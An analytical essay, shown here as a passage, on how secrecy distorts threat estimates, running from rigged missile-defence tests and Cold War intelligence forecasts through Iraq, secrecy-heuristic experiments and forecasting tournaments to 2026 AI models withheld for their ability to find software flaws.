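The people who exaggerated the Patriot's record mostly seem to have believed their own claims, but a few years earlier the Army had planned to fake a success in missile defence. Its Homing Overlay Experiment tested whether an interceptor could destroy a warhead by colliding with it. Earlier American interceptors had carried nuclear warheads because they could not get close enough to destroy a target without them. In each of four tests in 1983 and 1984, the Army launched a dummy warhead from California and an interceptor from Kwajalein in the Pacific. The interceptor found the target with an infrared sensor and opened a set of metal spokes 13 feet across to widen its reach. The first three interceptors missed, and the fourth hit its target on 10 June 1984.

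For the first two tests, the Army put explosives on the target so that a near miss would look like a hit. The aim, according to European Stars and Stripes' *Star wars tests allegedly rigged to deceive soviets* (1994), was to influence arms control talks, Soviet spending on countermeasures and Soviet views of American missile defence. The interceptors missed by too much for an explosion to look like a hit, and officials dropped the plan before the third test.

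The public first heard of the deception in August 1993, in a more damaging version. Four unnamed former officials told The New York Times that the Army had rigged the successful fourth test. They alleged that a radio beacon on the target had guided the interceptor to it, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Hasty Judgment on Star Wars Test*. The Los Angeles Times' *Congress, Soviets Fooled on ‘Star Wars,’ Paper Says* reported that they also said false data meant for Moscow had reached Congress and helped persuade it to spend more. Caspar Weinberger, the defence secretary at the time of the test, denied that anyone had deceived Congress. Other former officials said that the interceptor had no receiver to pick up a beacon.

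GAO's *Ballistic Missile Defense* (1994) largely cleared the fourth test. The target carried a beacon so that ground crews could track it for safety, but the interceptor had no receiver for the signal. The test data showed that the interceptor had steered by its infrared sensor and that the collision, not an explosive charge, had destroyed the target. GAO could establish this ten years later because the Army had recorded the test in detail. For the Patriot, GAO's auditors had access to the secret files just a year after the war, but the records they needed did not exist.

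GAO also found that the Army had made the target easier for the infrared sensor to see and had not told Congress. GAO considered the change reasonable because engineers were unsure how well the sensor would work, and it did not think the Army had misrepresented the result. The interceptor did hit the target, but legislators needed to know about the change to judge whether it could find a Soviet warhead, much as anyone judging a bomber crew's practice scores needed to know that the weather had been clear.

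### Fooling a rival and one's own legislature

If the explosives had worked in 1983, officials could have fooled the Soviet Union only by publicly describing the fake hit as real, because Soviet analysts could read American newspapers and public testimony. Members of Congress would have heard the same claim while deciding how much to spend on missile defence. Officials could have told a few members in secret, but those members could not have corrected their colleagues in open debate without exposing the deception. GAO found that the Pentagon never told Congress about the plan.

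A deception of this kind can also mislead the government carrying it out. It is safer when few people know about it, so most of the officials who repeat the false result will believe it and may plan later tests and budgets around an ability the weapon does not have. An officer quoted by the Los Angeles Times said the wider deception programme "wasn't designed to deceive Congress" and that others had used it improperly. The mistaken charge about the fourth test appeared in the same report, so the officer's account is weak evidence that Congress was deceived, but it describes a plausible way for that to happen.

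Officials could also exaggerate without any such plan. Aviation Week (1992) reported in September that the GAO had found that leaders of the Strategic Defense Initiative publicly overstated the results of four of seven important flight tests. The officials disputed most of the finding. An inflated test report misleads Congress in much the same way whether officials meant to frighten Moscow or to protect a budget.

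Once a deception plan becomes public, people may also stop believing true claims. Senator David Pryor, who had asked for the GAO investigation, read its findings and said he still thought the changes to the fourth target were part of a pattern of deception. The Army's history office complained in *The Homing Overlay Experiment* (The Eagle, 2007) that newspapers had trumpeted the accusation and largely ignored GAO's conclusion. The article quotes the finding that nobody rigged the fourth test, but does not mention that the Army had planned to fake the first two.

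## Estimates that were too low: the Soviet bomb, Soviet missiles and Iraq

Secrecy does not by itself push estimates upward. Stalin's security police ran the Soviet atomic bomb project deep inside the country, yet American agencies underestimated it, expecting the first bomb about four years later than it came.

### The bomb of August 1949

The CIA's analytical office first forecast the Soviet bomb on 31 October 1946, in one paragraph of a general paper on Soviet weapons, and expected it between 1950 and 1953. *How the CIA Missed Stalin's Bomb* (Steury, 2005) traces the later revisions. By December 1947 the analysts doubted that the Soviet Union could have a bomb before 1953. In July 1948, the CIA memorandum *Estimate of the Status of the Russian Atomic Energy Project* gave mid-1950 as the earliest date that was even "remotely possible" and mid-1953 as the most probable. The office repeated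 these dates on 24 August 1949, five days before the Soviet Union tested its bomb.

The analysts had few facts about the project, so they had reasoned from the supply of uranium, which they thought they could measure. The United States and Britain controlled most of the known high-grade ore, which was at least 50 percent uranium. Soviet ore often contained only 1 or 2 percent, and prewar geological surveys suggested there was little of it.

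The surveys had missed usable deposits in the Urals, and the analysts had evidence that should have made them suspicious. In December 1946 an engineer at a chemical plant in Bitterfeld, in Soviet-occupied Germany, reported that it was making very pure calcium, which is used to extract uranium metal from ore. The plant was soon shipping 30 tons a month, while the United States made 3 to 5 tons a year. Nobody had a non-nuclear use for that much calcium. The analysts calculated from the calcium figures that the Soviet Union could be producing as much as 60 tons of uranium metal a month. But in June 1947 they trusted the ore estimate instead and decided that Soviet ore could not support a project of that size.

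Even that figure was a weak reason to expect a late bomb. The analysts thought the Soviet Union already had 514 tons of uranium oxide, and the first large American plutonium reactor held only about 200 tons of uranium. A shortage of ore would therefore limit the number of bombs much more than it would delay the first one.

In the same report, the analysts worked out a worst case by assuming that Soviet scientists had just started a small pilot reactor, as American scientists had in December 1942, and would then work as fast as the Americans. The American bomb came 31 months after the reactor, so the earliest date for a Soviet bomb was January 1950. Steury thinks American experience was a poor guide because it left out what Soviet scientists gained from spies, from German colleagues and from knowing that a bomb would work. But the interval was almost exactly right, since Soviet physicists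 started their first reactor in December 1946 and tested a bomb 32 months later. The analysts started counting half a year late, then dismissed the result as an extreme and settled on 1953.

Soviet secrecy made the forecast difficult, but American intelligence had obtained the evidence from Bitterfeld despite it. Steury suggests that the analysts, most of whom were scientists, were more comfortable with geological data than with reports from agents. They were also isolated within their own government. According to the National Security Archive, they repeated the mid-1953 date after other American officials had detected the Soviet test, three days before President Truman announced it.

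The Soviet government had kept its bomb project secret partly to avoid provoking an American arms build-up. Ten years later Khrushchev boasted of missiles he did not have. A government that hides either its strength or its weakness leaves analysts short of facts, so whether they estimate too high or too low may depend partly on what that government wants others to believe.

### The missile build-up

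After satellites disproved the missile gap in 1961, American agencies began to underestimate the Soviet missile force. In February 1962, John McCone, the CIA's director, told President Kennedy that the estimates might be on the low side (Earman, 1962, *Memorandum from Earman to Deputy Director for Intelligence, Central Intelligence Agency*). But in March 1963, the agencies wrote in the State Department's *National Intelligence Estimate, NIE 11–4–63* (1963) that they had no evidence that the Soviets were trying to match American numbers.

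The agencies gave their reasons that October in an estimate the State Department has since published as *Soviet Capabilities for Strategic Attack* (1963). They argued that a very large missile force would strain an economy that also had to pay for missile defences and a space programme, and that Khrushchev wanted to spend more on civilian needs. They projected 400 to 700 intercontinental missile launchers for mid-1969. In 1964 they again judged that Moscow did not aim to match the United States. The Soviet force then grew from 224 intercontinental missiles in 1965 to 1,440 in 1970, about twice the highest number projected for mid-1969.

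The agencies forecast the near future much better. In October 1963 they expected 205 to 235 launchers by mid-1964, and Garthoff's *Estimating Soviet Military Intentions and Capabilities* gives the actual number as 209. Satellites could photograph a silo under construction, but in 1963 Soviet leaders may not yet have decided to build most of the silos that appeared later. Khrushchev fell from power in October 1964, and according to the CIA's history of the build-up, the agencies failed to recognise how much his successors would sacrifice for missiles. Some of the error therefore came from trying to predict a decision, and full access to Soviet files in 1963 might not have prevented it.

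In 1974 the nuclear strategist Albert Wohlstetter argued in *Foreign Policy* that the United States had been underestimating Soviet forces for a decade. He was attacking a common account of the arms race, in which American planners exaggerated the Soviet threat, built too many weapons in response and so provoked the Soviet Union into building more. He gave his evidence at greater length in a 1976 essay, reprinted in *Nuclear Heuristics* (Zarate and Sokolski, 2009).

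Wohlstetter collected the long-range forecasts of Soviet missiles and bombers that American defense secretaries gave Congress between 1962 and 1972. He could check 51 of them. The middle of the forecast range was too high in only two, and even the top reached the actual number in only nine.

Michael Nacht, a political scientist, replied that the forecasts had improved over time. Wohlstetter answered with an imaginary forecaster who predicts every year that a rival will add 10 missiles, while the rival always adds 100. In the first year, the forecast is a tenth of the real total. By the tenth year, the forecaster can already see 900 missiles and predicts 910, which is 91 percent of the real total of 1,000. The percentage is much higher, but the forecaster still misses 90 missiles a year. Wohlstetter therefore looked only at silos the Soviet Union had not yet begun at the time of each forecast.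 On average, the forecasts allowed for about a third of them, and that share fell over time.

The 51 forecasts are strong evidence about the 1960s, but weaker evidence of a general tendency than 51 independent forecasts would be, because officials were forecasting the same few forces year after year with much the same assumptions. If each forecast had been a separate coin toss, the chance of two or fewer coming out too high would be about one in 1.7 trillion. If land-based missiles, submarine missiles and bombers count as three tosses instead, the chance that all three come out too low is one in eight.

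Budget interests do not always raise an estimate. The Air Force had long given the highest forecasts, and in the mid-1960s it had as much reason as before to want a large Soviet threat. Yet by the autumn of 1964 even its top long-range figures were below what the Soviet Union went on to build, and in 1967 it accepted the common estimate.

Wohlstetter thought embarrassment over the missile gap was partly responsible for the low estimates. In January 1964 Robert McNamara, the Secretary of Defense, reminded Congress that earlier forecasts of Soviet missiles had been too high and asked it to bear this in mind. The midpoint of the new forecast for 1967 was 120 silos too low. But embarrassment could hardly explain why the errors grew as more silos appeared. Wohlstetter also blamed mirror-imaging. Many American strategists believed that a couple of hundred missiles aimed at cities were enough to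 deter an attack, and assumed that Soviet leaders agreed.

Morton Halperin and Jeremy Stone, two arms control specialists, objected that nobody believed the United States always overestimated. Wohlstetter replied by quoting Stone, who had written that the Defense Department "invariably exaggerates the Soviet threat".

A more serious objection is that Wohlstetter counted the wrong thing. Paul S. Warnke, whose grandfather had debated Wohlstetter in the 1970s, pointed out in the Arms Control Association's *Readers Continue the 1974 Wohlstetter-Warnke Debate* (2019) that American officials in the same period had overestimated Soviet multiple warheads and missile accuracy, and that the United States was well ahead in warheads. Gregory Jones, who had worked with Wohlstetter, defended the articles as an attempt to base policy on facts. Soviet records support Warnke on accuracy, but that does not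 make Wohlstetter's missile counts wrong, since American agencies expected too few Soviet missiles and also overestimated the accuracy of the ones they saw. According to Wohlstetter, even during the missile gap they underestimated the number of medium-range launchers by about as much as they overestimated the number of intercontinental ones.

### Iraq in 1991 and 2002

In 1990 American analysts commonly thought that Iraq was five to ten years from a nuclear weapon. After Iraq's defeat in 1991, United Nations inspectors found a much larger programme than expected. Iraqi scientists were trying several ways of enriching uranium, including a method, based on giant electromagnets, that the United States had used in the Second World War and then abandoned as inefficient. Later estimates suggested that Iraq had been perhaps one to three years from a bomb.

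In October 2002 the American agencies made the opposite mistake, writing in a National Intelligence Estimate that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons. Most of them also thought it had restarted its nuclear programme. After the invasion of March 2003, the Iraq Survey Group, an American-led search team, found that Iraq had ended its nuclear programme and destroyed its undeclared chemical weapons in 1991.

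Official investigators traced the second error partly to the first. A presidential commission led by Laurence Silberman and Charles Robb reported in 2005 that analysts who remembered the earlier underestimate had in effect demanded proof that Iraq did not have weapons. Lord Butler's 2004 review of British intelligence also found signs of overreaction to past mistakes. In the 2002 estimate, the agencies themselves cited what inspectors had discovered after the Gulf War as a reason to think they were probably seeing "only a portion" of Iraq's efforts.

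The memory of 1991 gave the agencies good reason to doubt that finding nothing meant Iraq had no active programmes, but it didn't justify confidence that it had them. If an analyst starts by thinking that an active programme is as likely as not, and spies and satellites would miss a real one three times in ten, finding nothing should lower the probability from 50 percent to 23 percent. If they would miss it nine times in ten, as the experience of 1991 might suggest, the probability falls only to 47 percent. In neither case does finding nothing make an active programme more likely. The agencies needed positive evidence to conclude that the programmes were active, and the evidence they had was poor.

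The judgement that Iraq was rebuilding its nuclear programme relied heavily on its purchases of strong aluminium tubes. CIA analysts thought the tubes were for centrifuges to enrich uranium. The Energy Department's specialists, who knew more about centrifuges, thought the tubes were probably for something else, and their dimensions matched those of an artillery rocket Iraq already made. The State Department's intelligence bureau also disagreed with the CIA. Readers of the secret estimate could see these dissents. The white paper that the government published in October 2002 said only that "some" specialists thought the tubes were for conventional weapons, without disclosing that these included the department with the most expertise.

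The white paper also omitted the agencies' admission that they had "little specific information" on Iraq's chemical weapons stockpile, but kept an estimate of the stockpile's size. The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence concluded in 2004 that removing such caveats had misrepresented the agencies' judgements to the public. Members of Congress could read the secret version but could not quote it in open debate. They voted to authorise war within a week of the white paper's release, and the government did not publish the main dissents until July 2003.

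Secrecy about sources misled people inside the government too. Most of the evidence for mobile biological weapons laboratories came from one Iraqi defector, code-named Curveball, whom German intelligence would not let American officers question properly. The Silberman–Robb commission concluded that he had made up his account. Some CIA officers had doubted him before the war, but Secretary of State Colin Powell did not hear of their doubts before presenting his claims to the United Nations. The agencies also relied on another defector in the 2002 estimate, although the Defense Intelligence Agency had labelled him a fabricator five months earlier.

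Iraq's own secrecy also mattered, because it had destroyed weapons in 1991 without inspectors present and could not easily prove that they were gone. But by early 2003 inspectors had returned to Iraq, and their findings were public. On 7 March Mohamed ElBaradei, head of the International Atomic Energy Agency, told the Security Council that they had found no sign of a revived nuclear programme. The American agencies did not withdraw their estimate, and the invasion began two weeks later.

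### Overcorrection and famous cases

Iraq and the missile forecasts of 1964 suggest that estimators overcorrect for their last mistake. The Soviet bomb may be another example. In August 1950, a year after the surprise test, CIA analysts estimated that the Soviet Union had 25 bombs available, but Garthoff notes that it had no stockpile of ready weapons at the time.

But errors would change direction fairly often by chance alone. In their main errors about Soviet nuclear forces, American analysts underestimated how soon the Soviet Union would have the bomb, then overestimated its early stockpile, its bombers and its intercontinental missiles. They underestimated the same missiles in the 1960s and overestimated missile accuracy in the 1970s. Across these six errors, the direction changed three times out of a possible five, about as often as it would in coin tosses. After overestimating bombers,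 the agencies overestimated missiles too, and their accuracy estimates were already too high before Team B. The written record is better evidence of overcorrection, because McNamara and the 2002 estimate both cited the previous error as a reason for their new judgement.

Counting well-known failures can't show whether estimates are more often too low or too high. Garthoff lists nine lesser errors from the 1950s that never became public controversies, four of them underestimates and five overestimates. The agencies underestimated Soviet military spending, medium bombers, uranium supplies and, early in the decade, the number of soldiers. They overestimated submarines, aircraft carriers, all-weather fighters, the early bomb stockpile and, later in the decade, the number of soldiers. The two errors that did become public controversies, the bomber gap and the missile gap, were both overestimates.

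Suppose that out of 100 badly wrong secret estimates, 50 are too high and 50 too low. If historians write about 20 of the overestimates but only 5 of the underestimates, readers will think that four out of five such errors are overestimates. The bias could also run the other way, because people remember a surprise. In September 1962 the agencies suggested that the Soviet Union would probably not put nuclear missiles in Cuba, a month before American officials learned that it had. Robert Kennedy later remembered that judgement as "without reservation", though the agencies had discussed the possibility of missiles there at some length.

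Successes are even easier to forget. In March 1957 the agencies estimated that the Soviet Union could launch a satellite by the end of the year, and Sputnik went up in October. *On the Accuracy of National Intelligence Estimates* (Smith, 1969) cites this estimate in reply to a senator who had accused the agencies of failing to foresee the launch. Smith, a senior CIA official, had once tried to calculate an overall accuracy score for the estimates and given up. Since 1950 the agencies had produced at least 1,200 estimates containing about 25,000 judgements. Most of the judgements were too easy to deserve credit, and many of the others could not be checked. He found that senior readers judged the whole output by the two or three estimates they cared about.

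Wohlstetter's method avoids some of these problems because he counted every forecast of a particular kind that he could find, including forgotten ones. Measuring the effect of secrecy would require doing the same for many weapons and countries, then comparing the results with open forecasts of similar things.

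## Whether secret information improves judgement: experiments and forecasting records

In the historical cases, secrecy came mixed with thin evidence, budget interests and fear of war, so nobody can cleanly measure its separate effect. Experimenters can measure part of that effect by giving two groups the same information and telling only one group that it was secret. Travers, Van Boven and Judd (2014), psychologists at the University of Colorado, did this in *The Secrecy Heuristic* and found that people tended to use a heuristic, or rule of thumb, that treats secrecy as a sign of quality. Other researchers have tested whether people with access to secrets make better forecasts, by scoring the forecasts of intelligence analysts and members of the public against what later happened.

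### The same document with a different label

In the first experiment, 97 Americans recruited through Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online jobs, played State Department advisers. They read one favourable and one unfavourable fact about each of four foreign politicians and said whether the United States should support each one. For example, a politician might have handled a border dispute well but appear to be a crook. The experimenters told some subjects that the unfavourable facts were classified and the favourable ones public, and told the others the reverse. Average support on a scale from 1 to 5 was 2.53 when the unfavourable facts were secret and 3.01 when the favourable facts were secret, according to *how secrecy can distort data* (2013), a press account of the work.

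The gap of 0.48 is about an eighth of the scale's length. It comes from moving the secret label from one fact to the other, so labelling a single fact secret would probably have had about half the effect. Secret praise helped a politician and secret criticism hurt, so the heuristic does not push judgements in a fixed direction. It would raise an estimate of a rival's weapons if the secret material was alarming and lower it if the material was reassuring.

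In the second experiment, 56 undergraduates read two real policy papers from 1995, one from the State Department and one from the National Security Council. The papers disagreed on whether the United States should try to stop a sale of fighter aircraft from Belarus to Peru. One carried a "declassified" stamp, and the students believed the other had always been public. Students who thought the National Security Council's paper had been secret rated its quality 8 out of 11, while those who thought it had always been public rated it 6.89.

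Richey (2013), in *Do Intel Analysts Believe Info Is Good Just Because It's Secret?*, reports a smaller difference, with average scores of 7.46 for secret information and 6.93 for public. If those averages cover both papers in this experiment, and the two groups of students were about the same size, the State Department's paper scored between 6.9 and 7 with either label. The other paper would then account for the whole effect, and the finding would be less general than it sounds.

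The last experiment used a 1978 memo by members of the National Security Council about selling fighter jets to Taiwan. According to the researchers' summary, which the security specialist Schneier (2013) quotes in *Secret Information Is More Trusted*, subjects who believed the memo had been secret rated it as more useful, important and accurate, and thought the council had acted more wisely in relying on it.

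Several of Schneier's readers objected that the subjects were being sensible, because officials writing for the public have an image to protect and the writer of a secret paper can use secret sources as well as open ones. Travers and colleagues accept that secret information is sometimes better. The objection is more convincing for accuracy than for reasoning. Students in Colorado could not check the facts about a Belarusian arms sale and had to rely on other cues, but they could judge the reasoning by reading the papers. Most subjects still thought the "classified" paper was better reasoned as well as more accurate.

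The first two experiments used online workers and students. One of Schneier's readers, who had read the full paper, noted that the researchers had deliberately picked obscure topics. People who know nothing about a subject have little except the label to go on. Trained analysts know more, and many have seen secret reports turn out to be wrong. But they also work in organisations that National Intelligence University (2023) describes as "modeled on and grounded in secrecy" from the beginning, which could strengthen the habit of giving secret information more weight.

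In 1947 American analysts misjudged the Soviet bomb because they trusted prewar geological surveys over secret reports of calcium shipments from Bitterfeld. Officials may have made the opposite mistake with the 1960 survey of Cuban opinion, which Senator Moynihan suspected they ignored because it was not classified. In *The effect of source reliability and information credibility*, Kelly, Budescu and colleagues (2025) had 74 intelligence analysts and 175 other people rate information that varied in how reliable its source was and how credible it seemed. Repeating the study with a secrecy label added would be an easy and direct way to test whether analysts share the students' habit.

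### Documents with something still missing

Travers and colleagues' subjects read papers that were no longer secret. People react differently when they can see that a government is still holding something back, as Nyhan, Dickinson and colleagues (2021) found in *Classified or Coverup?*

In 2014 the researchers asked 2,524 Mechanical Turk workers about TWA Flight 800, an airliner that exploded shortly after leaving New York in 1996, killing all 230 people on board. Investigators concluded that fuel vapour in a tank had ignited. Some people believe that a US Navy missile hit the plane by accident and that the government covered it up. One group in the experiment read three government documents supporting the official account. A second group read the same words, but with black boxes added over blank space so that passages seemed to have been censored. A control group read old recipes.

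| Group | Average belief in a conspiracy (1 to 6) | Share who leaned towards the conspiracy |
|---|---|---|
| Recipes only | 2.60 | 26% |
| Documents without black boxes | 2.32 | 18% |
| Documents with black boxes | 2.52 | 24% |

Without redactions, the documents reduced some people's belief in a conspiracy. Redactions removed about 70 percent of that effect, and what remained was too small to distinguish from chance. Subjects already inclined to believe in conspiracies did not react more strongly to the redactions than anyone else. In a second experiment, the researchers added a note explaining that the government had removed material to protect aviation safety and national security. This time both versions reduced belief in a conspiracy, but the redacted documents still did so less than the unredacted ones.

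The two sets of findings are compatible, because people reading a declassified memo see information that was once secret, while people reading a redacted document know that some information is still being withheld from them. But the studies also differed in whether readers had reason to suspect a cover-up. Readers of the Flight 800 documents had just learned that some people accused the government of one, while a paper on a Peruvian arms deal raises no such suspicion.

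Officials often reveal part of a secret anonymously. *Unnamed but Reassuring* (2024) reports two survey experiments on nationally representative samples. Statements from unnamed officials could raise support for using military force because people inferred that the policy would succeed. In another survey experiment, *Public Reactions to Secret Negotiations in International Politics*, respondents generally disliked secret talks between governments. They objected less if secrecy protected sensitive information or made an agreement more likely, and more if the government wanted to avoid criticism at home. All three experiments measured approval of a policy, not belief in a factual claim, and someone who dislikes secrecy can still trust the information it produces.

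### Volunteers against analysts with clearances

Trusting secret information more would be reasonable if people who had it made better forecasts. From 2011 to 2015 IARPA, the research arm of the US intelligence agencies, funded a tournament in which university teams recruited volunteers to forecast world events. The Good Judgment Project, led by Philip Tetlock and Barbara Mellers at the University of Pennsylvania, won. *The psychology of intelligence analysis* (Tetlock, 2015) describes more than 150,000 forecasts that 743 participants made over two years about 199 events.

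A typical question was whether there would be a significant attack on Israeli territory before 10 May 2014. The project called its best performers superforecasters. One of them, Elaine Rich, said of her research, "Usually I just do a Google search" (New Hampshire Public Radio, 2014).

The project graded forecasts with the Brier score, which for a yes-or-no question is 2(p − o)², where p is the probability the forecaster gave and o is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better. A forecaster who was certain scores 0 if right and 2 if wrong, and one who said 50 percent scores 0.5 either way. Because people could revise their forecasts, the researchers averaged the score over the days a question was open, and then over all the questions.

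Meanwhile, the intelligence agencies ran a prediction market where analysts with clearances traded on the same questions, according to Luckbox's *The Superforecasters*. Traders bought and sold contracts that paid out if an event happened, and the price served as the group's probability. Seth Goldstein and colleagues compared this market with the project's volunteer forecasters. According to the review *Comparing top forecasters and domain experts*, the analysts' market scored 0.23, while the project's best method of combining the volunteers' forecasts scored 0.15, about 35 percent lower (lower is better). Someone who always gave 66 percent to the outcome that occurred would match the market's score, and someone who always gave it 73 percent would match the volunteers'.

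Journalists turned this into the claim that superforecasters were 30 percent better than intelligence officers with classified information, which the review calls a misconception. The figure of 0.15 came from pooling the forecasts of ordinary volunteers and superforecasters. It was also the best result from several ways of combining them, and choosing the best method after seeing the results overstates its accuracy.

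More importantly, the volunteers' forecasts were pooled statistically and the analysts' came from a market, so the gap could be due entirely to the method and not to what each group knew. Method certainly mattered, since clearances cannot explain how far the Good Judgment Project beat the tournament's official control group. Its margin was 60 percent in the first year and 78 percent in the second, according to a passage quoted in AI Impacts' *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project*.

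According to another passage quoted there, the project beat the classified market by 25 or 30 percent, and superforecasters beat the project's own market, which ran on open information, by about the same margin. If so, the two markets were about equally accurate, although only one had traders with access to secrets. This comparison is fairer, and it is the best evidence from the tournament that classified information added little on these questions. It is not conclusive, because the two markets had different traders, who may not have tried equally hard.

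An analyst's clearance also doesn't guarantee a useful secret about the question at hand, or the time to look for one. Presidents read written reports rather than market prices, so researchers also compared the analysts' market with the agencies' reports, which seldom state probabilities. Analysts read the reports and estimated the probability each one seemed to imply. These estimates were less accurate than the market's forecasts, but the same readers' own forecasts, made after reading the reports, were slightly more accurate than the market's. The estimates also closely tracked the readers' own opinions, so it is doubtful that they measured the reports at all.

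### The Canadian record

David Mandel, a Canadian government psychologist, and Alan Barnes, a former official of Canada's Intelligence Assessment Secretariat, avoided this problem because the analysts they studied had put numbers on their forecasts. In *Accuracy of forecasts in strategic intelligence* (2014), they scored 1,514 forecasts from real intelligence reports written between 2005 and 2011. Yirka (2014), in *Researchers measure accuracy of forecasts in strategic intelligence*, reports that the forecasts came from two teams covering the Middle East and Africa. Policy Options gives an edited example, in which analysts judged it "very unlikely", or 1 in 10, that either of two countries would decide to launch an offensive war in the next six months.

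Mandel and Barnes measured calibration and discrimination. Forecasters are well calibrated if the events they give a 70 percent chance happen about 70 percent of the time. They discriminate well if they give higher probabilities to the events that happen than to the ones that don't. Both measures are necessary, because a forecaster who says 30 percent every time can be perfectly calibrated without separating likely events from unlikely ones. The Canadian analysts did very well on both, and senior analysts discriminated better than junior ones. When their probabilities were off, they were mostly too cautious. American agencies made the opposite mistake in February 1960, when they gave a narrow range for Soviet missiles that was far from the true number.

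Earlier research had found political experts to be much worse forecasters. In *Judging political judgment*, Tetlock and Mellers (2014) welcomed the Canadian study but worried about "apple-orange comparisons" with that research. Even an unskilled forecaster can score well on easy questions. For example, if wars of a certain kind break out in 5 percent of the cases an analyst considers, someone who knows only this rate and forecasts 5 percent every time gets an average Brier score of 0.095. That is better than the Good Judgment Project's volunteers managed on a different set of questions.

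The Canadian analysts chose what to forecast as part of their ordinary work. This makes the study realistic, but it means there was no outside standard for how hard the questions were, although discrimination was better on easier forecasts, as one would expect. The researchers could also score only forecasts with known outcomes. *A quantitative assessment of the quality of strategic intelligence forecasts* (Mandel, Barnes and Richards, 2013), an earlier government report on the same research, used only such forecasts, 1,422 in all. Above all, nobody without a clearance answered the same questions, so the study shows that analysts working in secret can forecast well, but not that the secrets helped them.

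It may not be typical of intelligence agencies either. Mandel and Irwin (2021) point out in *Tracking accuracy of strategic intelligence forecasts* that most agencies do not track the accuracy of their forecasts and so do not know how good they are. A unit that records numerical forecasts and lets researchers check them may well be better than average.

In the 1960s, Abbot Smith of the CIA gave up on an overall score for the National Intelligence Estimates because of obstacles that also affect the newer studies. For example, a forecast that two countries will not go to war in the next six months is often too easy to deserve much credit. Smith was defending his own agency, so his general confidence in the estimates is weaker evidence than his account of why they were hard to score.

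### Questions with public answers

A forecasting tournament needs questions that someone can settle from public information by a fixed date. That rule excludes many of the questions on which secret information should help most. Nobody could have scored a 1978 forecast of the SS-19's accuracy until Soviet records became available after the Cold War. According to Popular Science's *How a US intelligence program created a team of ‘Superforecasters’*, Warren Hatch, who runs the company that grew out of the Good Judgment Project, admits that its forecasts add little when little public information is available, as when leaders base a decision on classified data.

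Excluding such questions makes secrets look less useful than they are and leaves out the cases in which bad secrets do the most harm. Before the Iraq war, for instance, an outsider could not have known that the agencies' evidence on mobile weapons laboratories came mostly from one man who had made it up.

A better test would be to show the classified file on each question to a random half of a group of analysts, then score everyone's forecasts. Neither the tournament nor the Canadian study did this. Both also dealt mostly with political events a few months away, for which forecasters can look up how often similar events have happened. None of the studies tested forecasts of a new technology several years ahead, such as the American agencies' February 1960 projection of Soviet missile numbers for mid-1963. The agencies had no past frequency to look up, and it would have taken more than three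 years to get a single result to score.

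## AI capabilities announced but withheld in 2026

Forecasting tournaments leave out questions that public information can't settle, and AI companies raised several such questions in 2026. In April Anthropic announced a model that it considered too good at finding security flaws to release to the public. In December Anthropic and OpenAI disclosed that researchers testing their unreleased models had found weaknesses in encryption that the internet relies on. Anthropic published some of its evidence about the hacking model, but neither company published any about the encryption weaknesses, and governments, software makers and investors had to act without that evidence.

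### What Anthropic claimed for Mythos

When Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026, it wrote that the model had found thousands of serious, previously unknown software flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. The model could also write programs that exploited such flaws. Anthropic gave access to about a dozen large organisations, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, and to about 40 others that build or maintain important software. It said the scheme, called Project Glasswing, was meant to let defenders repair their software before attackers had an equally capable model.

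The precedent was GPT-2, a text generator that OpenAI announced in February 2019. OpenAI at first released only a much smaller version because it feared people would use the full model to mass-produce deceptive text. It released larger versions in stages and the full model that November, saying it had seen no strong evidence of misuse.

Anthropic described a handful of the flaws in detail after the software makers had fixed them. One had been in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, for 27 years. The company withheld more than 99 percent of the flaws it had found because the software makers had not yet fixed them. For some of these, it published cryptographic commitments, short codes that would let it prove later that it had the details at the time.

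The owners had confirmed and fixed the published flaws, so outsiders could be sure that Mythos had found real mistakes that experts had overlooked for years. The other 99 percent were much harder to judge. Anthropic chose the examples, and presumably chose impressive ones. The total also depended on what counted as a serious flaw, much as the Patriot's record depended on what the Army counted as a success.

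### Tests, objections and repairs

The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests frontier models, ran its own evaluation of Mythos Preview. In one exercise, the model completed a simulated 32-step attack on a company network in three of ten attempts. No earlier model had completed it. With only ten attempts, the 95 percent confidence interval for the success rate runs from 7 to 65 percent. The simulated network also had no defenders watching it, so the result, like the Air Corps's practice scores, reflected the attacker's performance in good conditions.

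Some sceptics argued that the ability was real but not special. Aisle, a company that sells AI security tools, gave small, cheap open-weight models the pieces of code containing the flaws Anthropic had showcased, and many of the models spotted the problem. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because finding the right piece of code is much of the work in a program with millions of lines, and that had already been done for the models.

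Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* reports that by June, Aisle was claiming its own system outperformed Mythos in several tests. It adds that researchers could already find many of the same bugs without such models, and that OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber did better than the newer Mythos 5 on key benchmarks. Aisle and OpenAI were Anthropic's competitors and had reasons to play Mythos down, but their results hardly suggest that Anthropic made up its claim. If other systems can do the same thing, the claim is easier to believe, and it is harder to argue that withholding one model will protect anyone for long.

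Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, supplied better evidence about the number of vulnerabilities. Its engineers ran Mythos Preview on their own code, and a version of Firefox released later in April fixed 271 vulnerabilities the model had found. Mozilla had little to gain from inventing flaws in its own product, and its staff had to do the repairs. This makes Anthropic's claim of "thousands" plausible, though it does not show how many of the 271 an attacker could have used.

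### Governments and a model they could not examine

In June the Trump administration was still debating how Anthropic should release Mythos 5 and a related model, Fable 5. *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) reports that the National Security Agency examines unreleased models more thoroughly than the public knew, and that the administration has rejected or pulled back several. Outsiders therefore can't infer much when a company hasn't released a model. The company may be cautious, the government may have objected, or the model may cost too much to run for everyone.

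Chinese officials had even less information. In August, Stan (2026) reported in *China is quietly anxious about Anthropic's Mythos* that they were privately worried about a model they could not get, and feared that the United States could turn it into an offensive weapon. China was meanwhile promoting cheap, open AI to the rest of the world. Reports of private anxiety are hard to check, but the worry was reasonable. Chinese engineers could confirm from the repairs to open-source software that Mythos found real flaws, but they could not tell whether American agencies had seen other flaws first and kept them for their own use. Similarly, American analysts in 1960 knew from test flights that the Soviet missile worked but not how many there were.

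Withholding the model also hurt defenders. A security researcher who spoke to Axios anonymously used frontier models to see how attacks were likely to develop. He worried that if Chinese models kept improving while access to the best American ones stayed restricted, defenders would have fewer ways to foresee new attacks.

### The notices of 2 December

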